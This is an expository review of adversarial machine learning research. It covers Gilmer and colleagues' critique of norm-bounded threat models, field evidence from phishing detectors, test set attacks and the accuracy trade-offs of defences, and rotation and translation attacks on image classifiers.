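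Biggio, Fumera and Roli earlier called a defence reactive if it adapts to attacks already under way and proactive if it must anticipate them. Several methods for detecting adversarial examples worked well on attacks that weren't designed to evade them, but failed against new attacks that Carlini and Wagner designed to do so. These failures showed that the methods were not proactive defences, but left open whether they would be useful as reactive ones. Gilmer and colleagues thought that clearer rules might have avoided the cycle of proposals and refutations. In spam and malware, attackers and defenders take turns adapting to each other for years, so a defence that works until the attackers adapt can still be useful.

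### A scenario for each attacker

As an example of content-preserving changes, Gilmer and colleagues imagined a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid. Software compares the stream with the copyrighted one and shuts down any match. The pirate has to keep the fight watchable, but the viewers are on the pirate's side and will put up with odd cropping or a large border. Real pirates already film television screens, and some have hidden films inside 360-degree videos. Someone who posts a compromising photograph to harass a person must also preserve its content, because the picture has to show the victim clearly. The people who see that picture neither help the attacker nor look out for an attack.

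Neither of these attackers really receives the random starting point that the definition requires. The pirate has one particular fight to show, so a filter's average accuracy over thousands of videos is weak evidence of whether some version of that fight will get through.

Gilmer and colleagues admitted that the voice assistant is a harder case. An attacker hides a command in a voicemail or television advertisement so that a device in someone's home unlocks a door or buys something. The sound has to seem innocent only if a person is listening and the device does not confirm the order aloud. An attacker who does not mind a spoken confirmation probably does not mind a strange noise either, and then has no constraint. Researchers had already built one attack that used commands people could not understand and another that used recordings 99% similar to the original. Gilmer and colleagues wondered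 how much less suspicious the second would seem than a short burst of noise, and thought the answer would depend on where the device was.

They used face recognition as a clearer example of an attack in which the input must not arouse suspicion. Every member of a group is banned from a building, and the group succeeds if any one of them gets in. Cameras check faces against a list of banned people. Guards make sure that everyone's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour, but do not know the banned people by sight. The group can choose whichever member is easiest to disguise and use any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Without the guards, the disguise would not have to look like one.

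Spam and malware are the most familiar content-constrained attacks. A spammer who sends an advertisement as an image designs it from scratch to get past the filter, so there is no original for it to resemble. Malware authors control every part of their programs, and the more sophisticated authors already encrypt the harmful part and vary the code that decrypts it. Companies that use statistical malware detectors often assume that a motivated attacker could fool them, so they use the detectors where attackers have little incentive to try, such as catching known malware used by unsophisticated criminals or routing suspicious files to the right expert.

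A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition has the most freedom. Nobody else is watching, so the thief can hold anything in front of the camera, even something that doesn't look like a face to a person. The attack is targeted because the phone must recognise the input as its owner's face.

Gilmer and colleagues had no scenario for indistinguishable changes. They accepted that many attackers would prefer a less noticeable change, which is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it. But an attacker who cannot find an invisible change can make a visible one or start from a different input, and a defence that covers only invisible changes protects against neither.

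### The usual motivating stories

Papers on norm-bounded defences sometimes mentioned real threats, most often an altered stop sign that makes a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker who wants this can knock the sign over, and they included a photograph of a toppled stop sign. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. An attacker could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of another sign. A subtle alteration takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual software. Even the best-known altered signs in the research literature carried conspicuous stickers.

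Self-driving cars also have to cope with signs that have blown down, signs that were never put up, and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs on them. No detector finds every stop sign, so a designer must make the car safe even when the detector misses one. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a detector that resists tiny changes but misses ordinary signs more often.

This argument is hard to answer as a claim about effort, but weaker as a claim that the two attacks are equivalent. Human drivers can see that a sign is lying on the ground, and a road crew will put it back. A sign that looks normal to people but fools self-driving cars endangers only those cars, and could stay in place much longer. Gilmer and colleagues allowed that subtlety would sometimes strengthen the attack, but argued that an attacker can do without it.

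They found similar problems with the other stories:

- **Malware:** Two papers had defended malware detectors against attackers who change only a few of the features that the detector extracts from a file. Malware authors have no reason to count those changes, or to begin with a random malicious file from the defender's training data.
- **Face recognition:** One proposed attacker wears printed eyeglass frames to pass as a particular person at a checkpoint. If a guard is present, a good prosthetic mask is the better choice, because it can fool the guard as well as the software.
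- **Licence plates:** A driver might alter a plate so that traffic cameras misread it. The driver has some reason to keep the plate looking normal, in case the police stop the car for something else. But people can review the photographs, and anyone who receives a ticket by mistake can challenge it. A retractable cover or fake mud would defeat the human reviewer too.
- **Cheques:** A forger might alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. A bank employee who compares the image with the transaction would notice the mismatch, so ordinary forgery may well last longer.

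The licence plate example comes closest to justifying a focus on indistinguishable changes, because the attacker starts with a particular plate and has a reason to keep it looking similar. But the driver needs a plate that looks unremarkable at the roadside, and a muddy plate can do so without resembling a clean one.

All of these judgements depend on how the systems work, which Gilmer and colleagues had not studied. They called their scenarios sketches and a cursory first step. Their evidence that attackers had beaten a phone's face recognition was a magazine report about hackers who said they had done it. They cited a seller's website for a spray that makes licence plates unreadable in photographs. They did not estimate the cost of any attack, though much of the argument is about which attack is cheaper.

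Failing to find an example does not prove that none exists. But a single convincing case would have been enough to motivate work on indistinguishable changes, and more than fifty papers had not supplied one. The argument about attackers' freedom of action is stronger than the individual scenarios because it holds for any attacker who can fall back on a visible change, whatever the details of the system.

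### Evidence from phishing pages

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for records of what attackers had done. They shared the aims of Gilmer and colleagues but criticised them for focusing on computer vision and deep learning, and for discussing only research from before 2018. The team, which included employees of Meta and the security company Norton, first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

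They then turned to a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that imitate a real company to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to check a screenshot of each page for features such as logos and login forms, and it passes uncertain cases to a human analyst. In July 2022, it marked as uncertain 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most targeted websites. Two of the researchers went through these pages by eye, looking for possible adversarial examples, and stopped when they had found 100, after about 4,600 pages. Most of the rest had been marked uncertain because they were unlike the detector's training data, for instance when a company had a new logo.

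The 100 pages relied on simple tricks. The phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, used cropping on 20, left out the company's name on 16, and left out its logo on 13. Others stretched the logo, put a pattern behind it, or misspelled words such as "password". The counts add up to 147, so some pages used more than one trick. Phishers have used many of these methods for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image.

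This is better evidence than a thought experiment, but the way the pages were selected favours visible tricks. The researchers saw only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so an attack good enough to make it confidently accept a page would never have reached them. They also searched by eye, so they could have mistaken a logo with a carefully computed, nearly invisible change for an ordinary copy. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that they could not rule out the use of gradients, and that only the attackers could say for certain. When they presented *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* at a conference, they put the title's claim as a question on a closing slide and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

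Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, avoided part of this problem by looking at pages that detectors missed. They tested detectors from the research literature on 451,514 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, which imitated 270 brands. They then reviewed 6,000 failures by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. For the four detectors that work by recognising logos, obvious differences from the genuine logo or page accounted for 35% to 76% of the failures. The differences included missing logos, new colours, added text and logos that the company no longer used.

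In the remaining failures, the logo looked much like the real one, and Ji and colleagues thought attackers might have perturbed it deliberately. One of the detectors, Phishpedia, compares the logo on a page with a list of known logos and counts a similarity score of at least 0.83 as a match. Of 206 similar-looking logos that it located correctly but failed to match, 190 scored between 0.6 and 0.83. In one Facebook example, the changes seemed to be in places that might affect the detector more than a person.

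The scores are weak evidence of intent. Phishpedia misses a logo only when the score falls below the threshold, so any set of missed logos would have low scores, and resizing or compressing an image could also lower them. It is also unclear whether the phishers were trying to fool these particular detectors. An outdated logo, for example, may only mean that someone copied an old page.

Ji and colleagues also made their own altered pages for 110 brands and gave them misspelled web addresses. With the logos unchanged, Phishpedia flagged 67.7% of the pages as phishing. Perturbing the logos with PGD, the standard gradient attack on image classifiers, reduced this to 58.3%. Recolouring the logos reduced it to 17.9%, and removing them reduced it to 11.4%. A phisher trying to evade this detector therefore has little reason to use a gradient attack, although a page without a logo may fool fewer victims,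 which these figures do not measure.

Phishing is a hard test of Gilmer and colleagues' argument because a phishing page benefits from looking like the site it imitates. Yet the victim sees only the fake page, without the original beside it, and many phishers evidently consider a blurred logo good enough. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the page has to be non-suspicious and carry a working login form, but it does not have to be indistinguishable from the original.

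### What attackers can learn about the model

The field evidence also bears on the attacker's knowledge. Much research assumes that an attacker can at least send a model inputs and read its answers. Apruzzese and colleagues described how Facebook's defences against spam make even this difficult. They have four layers:

- **Automation:** detects scripts and bots, which blocks attacks that send many queries in a short time.
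- **Access:** looks for fake or stolen accounts.
- **Activity:** looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast.
- **Application:** classifies the content itself, for example as nudity or hate speech.

Only the last layer resembles the classifier that most papers attack. A spammer whose post disappears usually cannot tell which layer caught it, and the system may respond differently to the same post the next time. This account comes from the company that runs the system, which gives no figures on how often spammers get through.

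An attacker with better access still has to weigh effort against reward. In a 2021 contest, participants altered the code of ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked in a browser. They could not see inside the detectors but received a score for every page they submitted. Four teams succeeded on every page. The winners needed 320 queries, the third-place team 608 and the fourth-place team 9,982. Researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by its number of queries, and by that measure the winners' attack was the most efficient. But the winners were two experts who waited to see how others did and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while one person working alone had taken third place by day 12. The fourth team had probably automated its queries and spent little human effort.

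Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that counting queries hides the time and expertise an attack takes. They also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021, and found that only three gave any cost in money. Of the 88 papers, 63% dealt with images, 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and one in five tested a real system.

More recent work on security software mostly agrees. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that monitor a network for intruders. Outsiders cannot see the model or query it freely, and they cannot change the measurements it uses independently because those measurements depend on one another. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are a more likely threat. The paper bases this argument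 on earlier work by Apruzzese and others, not on new incidents.

An attacker without gradients can still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best, and repeats. This attacker pursues the same goal as one with gradients, though less efficiently, and could end up with a similar file. Attackers' use of crude methods also reflects the defences they have met so far. If blurring a logo stopped working, some phishers might find a more careful search worth the trouble.

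### How NIST defines evasion

Official terminology has only partly moved away from small perturbations. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to give later standards a common vocabulary. They define an evasion attack as one that generates adversarial examples, which are inputs whose classification the attacker can change to any chosen class, "often with only minimal perturbation". "Often" allows for larger changes, but when they discuss images, they write that a perturbation must be so small that people still recognise the picture correctly. This treats two of Gilmer and colleagues' action spaces as one, since people can recognise a picture after a very large change.

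Their real-world cases look quite different from the definition. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face recognition service that US state agencies used to check identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up photographs and videos of someone else. In a later case, federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These attackers needed the software to accept a face as the right one, and had no original image to stay close to. The other case involving actual criminals comes from the phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues, including Hyrum Anderson, who also helped to write the NIST taxonomy.

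Vassilev and colleagues list several more evasions of commercial malware detectors and e-mail filters, but these were the work of researchers and led to no attacks in the wild. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) makes the same objection to many supposedly real cases, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Academics had staged some without malice, and in others the attack would not have served a real attacker's goals.

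The NIST taxonomy still covers white-box attacks extensively. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks assume the attacker knows a great deal, and they call black-box attacks the most practical. They study white-box attacks mainly to test systems and defences against the worst case.

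## Test error, the test set attack and the case for keeping the norm ball

A model's test error is the share of unmodified test images that it labels wrongly. Research on norm-bounded attacks usually accepts a rise in this error in exchange for robustness. Gilmer and colleagues argued that the rise is itself a security problem, because an attacker can use ordinary mistakes as well as engineered ones. This half of their critique is about how to measure a defence, and one co-author disagreed with part of it.

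### Attacks that change nothing

In a test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. If the model's error rate on such inputs is r, this takes 1/r attempts on average. Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed had some test error, so the attack works against all of them. Many defences also make the attack easier by increasing test error. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images mislabels 12.7% of unmodified test images, while the same architecture with ordinary training mislabels 4.8%. An attacker who picks test images at random needs about 8 attempts against the defended network and about 21 against the ordinary one.

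Gilmer and colleagues illustrated the test set attack with Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. The app is fairly accurate on ordinary photographs, but people on Twitter had posted pictures that fooled it, including ones of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. These people could not see inside the model and presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues regarded the granola bar and the cone as test set attacks because nobody had done much to stage them. People tend to post the pictures that work, so the collection doesn't show how many attempts failed.

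An attacker can greatly increase a classifier's error rate by reusing a single mistake. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, gave the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 2% test error and an attacker who has 10,000 attempts. The attacker finds a mistake after about 50 images and submits the same image for the other 9,950 attempts, which brings the error rate to 99.51%. Robust accuracy does not capture this because it takes the worst case over perturbations but the average over starting images, as if attackers could not choose the image.

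How much this matters depends on what the attacker risks by failing and whether any misclassified input would serve the purpose. Goodfellow gave the example of someone trying to get a fake image past a detector, who can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and could do damage with any of many images. Even a detector with 99% accuracy offers little protection, because the attacker can spread the one image that passes. By contrast, someone trying to fool face recognition at a guarded entrance risks arrest with each attempt, so a low average error rate deters attackers, though much less if they can buy a copy of the software and practise at home.

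Gilmer and colleagues recommended reducing test error and the total volume of inputs that a model gets wrong. Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, replied in 2019 that this would not stop an attacker who keeps resubmitting inputs the model gets wrong. In one example, limiting the attacker to a 5% error rate would require a test error of about 1 in 10,000, and many tasks probably contain more ambiguous inputs than that. Giving random answers doesn't help enough, because the attacker can keep submitting any input that the model mislabels more than half the time. Goodfellow suggested models that continue to change after deployment, but offered only a simple example and no practical defence.

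Each position is reasonable for a different kind of attacker. An attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually find whatever mistakes exist. An attacker who loses an account after a few failures may never find a mistake that occurs on one in 10,000 inputs, but will probably find one that occurs on one in eight.

### When a defence is worth its cost

If a defence gains accuracy under attack and loses it on clean inputs, whether to use it depends on how often attacks occur. Let q be the share of inputs that come from attackers, G the accuracy gained on attacked inputs, and C the accuracy lost on clean ones. Over all inputs, the defence gains qG and loses (1 − q)C, so it pays only when

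qG > (1 − q)C, which is the same as q > C / (C + G)

Gilmer and colleagues reprinted a plot applying this reasoning to adversarial logit pairing, a defence from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow's *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Logits are the scores a network computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities. The defence adds a penalty to adversarial training when the logits for an image and its attacked version differ, which pushes the network to treat the two alike. On ImageNet, under targeted white-box attacks with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, an undefended network was 0.7% accurate and the defended one 27.9%. Accuracy on clean images fell to 72%.

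In the plot, the break-even point was 7.1%, so the defence is worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs are attacks of this kind. Given the gain of 27.2 points, this implies a loss of about 2.1 points on clean images. The plot also included a network that had ordinary adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. At every value of q, one of the other two networks had higher overall accuracy than this one, even though it was more accurate than the logit-pairing network on clean images and more robust than the undefended network.

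In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a keynote lecture from June 2018, Goodfellow listed the assumptions behind the plot: all errors are equally harmful, and attackers are equally common whichever model they face, although a weaker model may attract more of them. The first assumption is easy to relax. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the gain counts ten times as much and the break-even point falls from 7.1% to about 0.8%. The weights can also go the other way. Gilmer and colleagues note that, for a spam filter, losing an important e-mail is worse than letting an advertisement through.

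A third assumption caused more trouble, because accuracies under attack are only upper bounds that a better attack could lower. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reported such an attack in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, in the same month that Gilmer and colleagues published their critique. They ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the models that Kannan and colleagues had released, where the original tests had used at most 10. At the same budget of 16/255, accuracy under targeted attack fell from the published 27.9% to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. The training had made the loss surface around each image bumpier, which slowed gradient attacks but did not stop them.

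Under the stronger attack, the defence gains at most 0.6 points, even if the undefended network's accuracy is zero. It still loses 2.1 points on clean images, so the new break-even point is reached only when attacks make up about 78% of inputs, or about 95% if the attacks are untargeted. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said privately that their published figures came from different, unreleased models, so strictly speaking the attack broke only the released ones.

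The rule still holds, but any break-even point calculated with it is only as accurate as the estimate of G. When an undefended network already has almost no accuracy under attack, a better attack can only reduce G and raise the break-even point, so published figures of this kind make the defence look better than it is. The rule also has to use the attack that people expect. If attackers submit unmodified images, a defence that raises test error loses accuracy on their inputs too, and no value of q makes it worthwhile.

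Gilmer and colleagues proposed a check for weak evaluations. An attacker with more freedom can always copy one with less, so a defence should never score higher against the stronger attacker. They called such a result hardness inversion. If a defence keeps more accuracy against white-box attacks than black-box ones, for instance, the white-box attack has probably missed errors it could have found. Adversarial logit pairing would have passed the check, since its published accuracy was 46.7% against black-box attacks and 27.9% against white-box ones. The check can expose some bad evaluations, but passing it is only weak evidence that an evaluation is sound.

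### Scribbling on the background

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had withstood many attacks within its L-infinity bound of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues tested it with content-preserving changes, requiring only that the image clearly show the original digit.

Their first attack changed only background pixels. They counted a pixel as foreground if it lay within two steps, horizontally or vertically, of any pixel brighter than 0.7. The attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. The changes were so large under every Lp norm that a ball containing them would also contain images of other digits. Enlarging the ball therefore cannot solve the problem, for the reasons the human studies of pixel distance had shown.

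The second attack was cruder. The attacker drew a line at a random angle across the image and tried again if the network still gave the right answer. Finding an error took a median of 6 queries. The attacker needed no gradients, training data or knowledge of the network's architecture.

Gilmer and colleagues expected the defence to fail, since its designers had trained it only for small L-infinity changes and others had already beaten it with small changes in other norms. By the standards of Carlini and colleagues, neither attack counts as a break, because an attack must stay within the threat model that the defence states. But they regard attacks outside that model as useful evidence that a defence may have limited practical value. The demonstrations show that resisting the best norm-bounded attacks of the time did not protect the network from someone who could draw lines on an image. They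 don't show whether adversarial training made the network better or worse at ignoring lines, because they lack matching figures for an undefended network.

For attackers like this, Gilmer and colleagues suggested measuring test error on randomly transformed images, including some transformations not used in training. Random sampling underestimates the error a clever attacker can cause, but it is much easier to do correctly than a search for the worst case.

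### Does test error imply nearby errors?

If small perturbations succeeded because of ordinary test error, the two kinds of research would have the same goal. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first called *Adversarial Spheres*, proved such a link for an artificial task. The model classifies points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The spheres have many dimensions, 500 in the main experiment, and the labels are never ambiguous.

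A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. That is very close in this space, where the two nearest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is geometric. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. To keep errors as far as possible from typical points, one would gather them all into a cap around one pole. But a cap that covers even 1% of the surface has to reach almost to the equator, where most of the points are. If the model errs on a fraction μ of an n-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

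Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to 1 in 10 million only raises the distance to about 0.23. The bound holds for any model, and the networks that Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained came close to it. On this task, then, the only way to gain much robustness is to make far fewer errors.

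The same researchers checked MNIST and found that real images are different. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data but lay 6.59 away from the average digit under the L2 norm. An ordinary network they trained had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. A theorem based on the error rate alone therefore could not explain why errors lie so close to MNIST digits. Unlike the sphere, MNIST varies much more in some directions than in others, which leaves room to put errors far away. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) also considered it unclear whether such theorems apply to images, and developed a way to estimate from a dataset how close errors have to be.

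Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found a closer link by looking at errors on noisy images instead of clean ones. They added Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount with standard deviation σ. For a linear model, whose boundary between classes is flat, the share μ of noisy copies that the model gets wrong fixes the L2 distance d from the original image to the nearest error:

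d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1% on noisy copies, the distance d from the original image to the nearest error is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is more than 20 times further away, at σ√3072, or about 5.54. The noise is spread over all 3,072 values, and only a small part of it moves the image towards the boundary. An attacker can apply that part alone and so reach an error with a much smaller change.

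The neural networks that Ford and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly behaved as if they were linear. For each image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used PGD to look for the nearest error, which usually lay at about the distance predicted by the formula for linear models. One model classified 0.1% of noisy copies of an ImageNet panda photograph as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an error of another class at only 0.024, so the formula gives the usual scale of the distance, but an attacker can find much closer errors.

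Their work also suggests testing defences on images with Gaussian noise, which takes little effort. Several published defences brought no improvement on such images. These defences only hid the gradient from attackers, which had made them look stronger than they were, and this test might have exposed them earlier.

The link has several limits:

- **It concerns noisy images.** A model can have low error on clean images and high error in noise, so reducing ordinary test error need not move the nearest error further away. The part of the result that Ford and colleagues proved for every model also concerns the distance from a noisy image to an error, and not the distance from the clean original.
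- **It has exceptions.** Adversarial training made the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resist small perturbations without improving its accuracy in noise.
- **It does not extend to every visible change.** Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 helped with noise and blur but did harm in fog and at low contrast. On the most severe contrast change, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate and the ordinary one 85.7%.

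Other work complicates the advice to reduce test error. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robustness to perturbations and ordinary accuracy conflict in a simple setting. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) is more hopeful. It reports that the extra test error from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrinks as labelled training data grows, which suggests that it could disappear with enough data. None of this contradicts the result for spheres. Current image models may be so far from any such bound that they can gain robustness while losing some accuracy.

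### Goodfellow's dissent

Gilmer and colleagues wrote that a model that errs on a larger volume of inputs should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagreed in a signed subsection of the same paper, arguing that the total volume of errors is usually irrelevant. In ordinary use, the frequency of errors matters. In security, it also matters whether an attacker can find errors easily and repeat them reliably, and whether the same errors fool other models.

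For each image and perturbation budget, the fast gradient sign method produces a single altered image. Together these images take up no volume in the space of possible inputs, so random sampling would never find one. Yet most undefended models are very likely to misclassify the altered image, and anyone with the gradient can compute it in one step. A defence that removed only these errors would leave the volume of errors unchanged but take away the attacker's easiest method.

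The spheres support Goodfellow on this point, since 20 million random points revealed no errors but a gradient search found them easily. The objection is sound, so neither volume nor test error is enough to judge security. But it is not a reason to favour small perturbations over other attacks. A random line that fools a model after six attempts is easy to find, and a misclassified test image fools the model every time, so both meet Goodfellow's own criteria.

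Goodfellow also objected to treating the standard test set as representative of real use. It is too optimistic in most cases to assume that an attacker is never present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. A designer should instead estimate the actual mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs, which was the purpose of the break-even plot. Gilmer and colleagues would probably accept this, as they also asked researchers to state which inputs they expect and how much each kind of error matters.

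### Reasons to keep the norm ball

Some supporters of norm-bounded research never claimed that it described real attackers. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow called the norm ball a "toy game" and compared it to the fruit fly in biology, a simple subject that many laboratories can study in the same way. On this view, the ball's size has little to do with what people can see, and should be as large as possible without changing the correct label. Kannan and colleagues likewise described the ball as a simplified task and warned that their defence could not secure a real system.

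Gilmer and colleagues did not object to basic research of this kind, and a footnote gives Goodfellow's opinion that it may later help with security. They suggested that researchers present such work as a contribution to machine learning. But they noted that the best solutions so far optimised the norm-bounded score directly and did not seem to carry over to harder problems. The background attack confirmed that one of these solutions did not carry over.

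Carlini and colleagues gave two reasons to study worst-case perturbations even when there is no attacker. The first is reliability. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while a deliberate search may find it. The second is to compare machines with people. Classifiers that match human accuracy on ordinary photographs can do no better than guessing after changes that would not mislead a person. Both reasons still hold despite the critique, although the second requires a perturbation limit small enough that people still give the original label.

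Their security argument is more ambitious. They accept that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited" and that robustness within the norm ball does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. But they think a model that fails within the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, so the ball is a useful place to start.

The reasoning works if the realistic attacker can make every change in the norm ball and has enough knowledge of the model, or enough queries, to find the right one. Someone who uploads an image file controls every pixel and can make small changes as well as large ones. Someone who holds a printed mask up to a camera lacks that control, as does an intruder whose network traffic can only take certain forms. Small-norm robustness is therefore necessary against a white-box attacker with full control of the pixels, but it may not be necessary against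 the others.

But being necessary does not make it the right first step. Gilmer and colleagues used the same form of argument for simple attacks. A model that fails when someone adds a random line will also fail against an expert who can add lines, so defending against that expert also requires resistance to random lines. This resistance is far easier to measure because it takes no search for the worst case. A designer who has to choose between the two should start with the more likely attack, and evidence from phishing pages suggests that simple attacks are more likely.

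The claim that well-defined problems help researchers make progress has held up better. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye could refute adversarial logit pairing within months because Kannan and colleagues had stated an exact budget and released their models. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against large language models, argues that the newer problems are less clearly defined than small perturbations and harder to solve and evaluate, so researchers struggle to tell whether a defence has improved anything. It also calls robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem on which progress has nevertheless been slow, so the easy first step has taken much longer than its proponents hoped.

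## Rotated, shifted and warped images

Rotating an image slightly or shifting it a few pixels seldom changes what it shows, but can put it far outside any usable norm ball. Making such a change also requires no knowledge of the model. Two papers from the winter of 2017–2018 used these kinds of changes to attack image classifiers. One rotated and shifted the whole image, and the other moved each pixel by its own small distance.

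### Measuring the smallest harmful change

*Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already looked for the smallest rotation, shift or change of size that makes a classifier change its label. It measured the size of a transformation as the length of the shortest path of tiny steps from the original image to the transformed one, where the length of each step is the L2 distance between successive images. The direct L2 distance between the original and transformed images was unsuitable because it stops growing once an object no longer overlaps its old position. The search tried transformations on a grid, smallest first, and stopped at the first one that changed the label.

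They tested small networks on CIFAR-10. For images of average robustness or less, people could hardly see the smallest transformation that changed the best network's classification. Accuracy was a poor indicator of robustness to these transformations. Adding a third layer to a two-layer network cut its error rate only from 25.0% to 22.7%, but made it much more robust to rotations and shifts.

Grid search becomes impractical as the number of adjustable quantities grows. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, used the gradient instead. At each step they computed how the pixels should change to fool the model, kept only the part of that change that a small rotation, shift or rescaling could produce, and applied it. On MNIST, with all three transformations allowed, this took 3.1 seconds per image, compared with 29.5 for grid search. The transformations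 it found were about 1% larger on average than those from grid search, or 9% larger when only shifts were allowed. The extra speed made it possible to test ImageNet networks. In one case, a barely perceptible transformation made AlexNet label a sorrel horse as a basset hound.

### The rotation and translation attack

Fawzi and Frossard had asked how small a harmful transformation can be. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, the later title of *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, fixed a range of modest transformations and asked whether any of them fools the model. Their attack has three parameters: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With the centre of the picture at (0, 0), the pixel at (u, v) moves to

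u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

For example, rotating an image by 30° and then shifting it 3 pixels horizontally moves a pixel at (10, 0) to about (11.7, 5). New positions usually fall between pixels, so the software blends the brightness of neighbouring pixels. It fills any empty corners with black.

Engstrom and colleagues let the attacker rotate a picture by up to 30° either way and shift it by up to roughly 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. They chose these limits to keep the pictures looking similar, but did not test the limits on people.

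They searched this range in three ways. Grid search tried 31 angles and 5 values for each of the two shifts, or 775 combinations. The "worst of 10" attack tried ten random combinations and kept the most damaging. Both of these attacks need only the model's outputs. The third search started from a random combination and took 200 gradient steps, which requires full knowledge of the model. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

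| Network | Unmodified images | One random change | Worst of 10 | Gradient search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity adversarial training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 81.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity adversarial training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 33.2% | 6.0% |
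| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

A single random change lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 30 points, so tilted and off-centre pictures can cause errors without any attacker. Combining shifts and rotations lowered accuracy much more than using either alone. On MNIST, the ordinary network kept 89.8% accuracy when grid search could only shift the digits, 71.0% when it could only rotate them, and 26.0% when it could do both.

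Rotating a picture can push part of it out of the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this loss caused the models' errors. They surrounded each picture with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view and trained new networks on the bordered pictures. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

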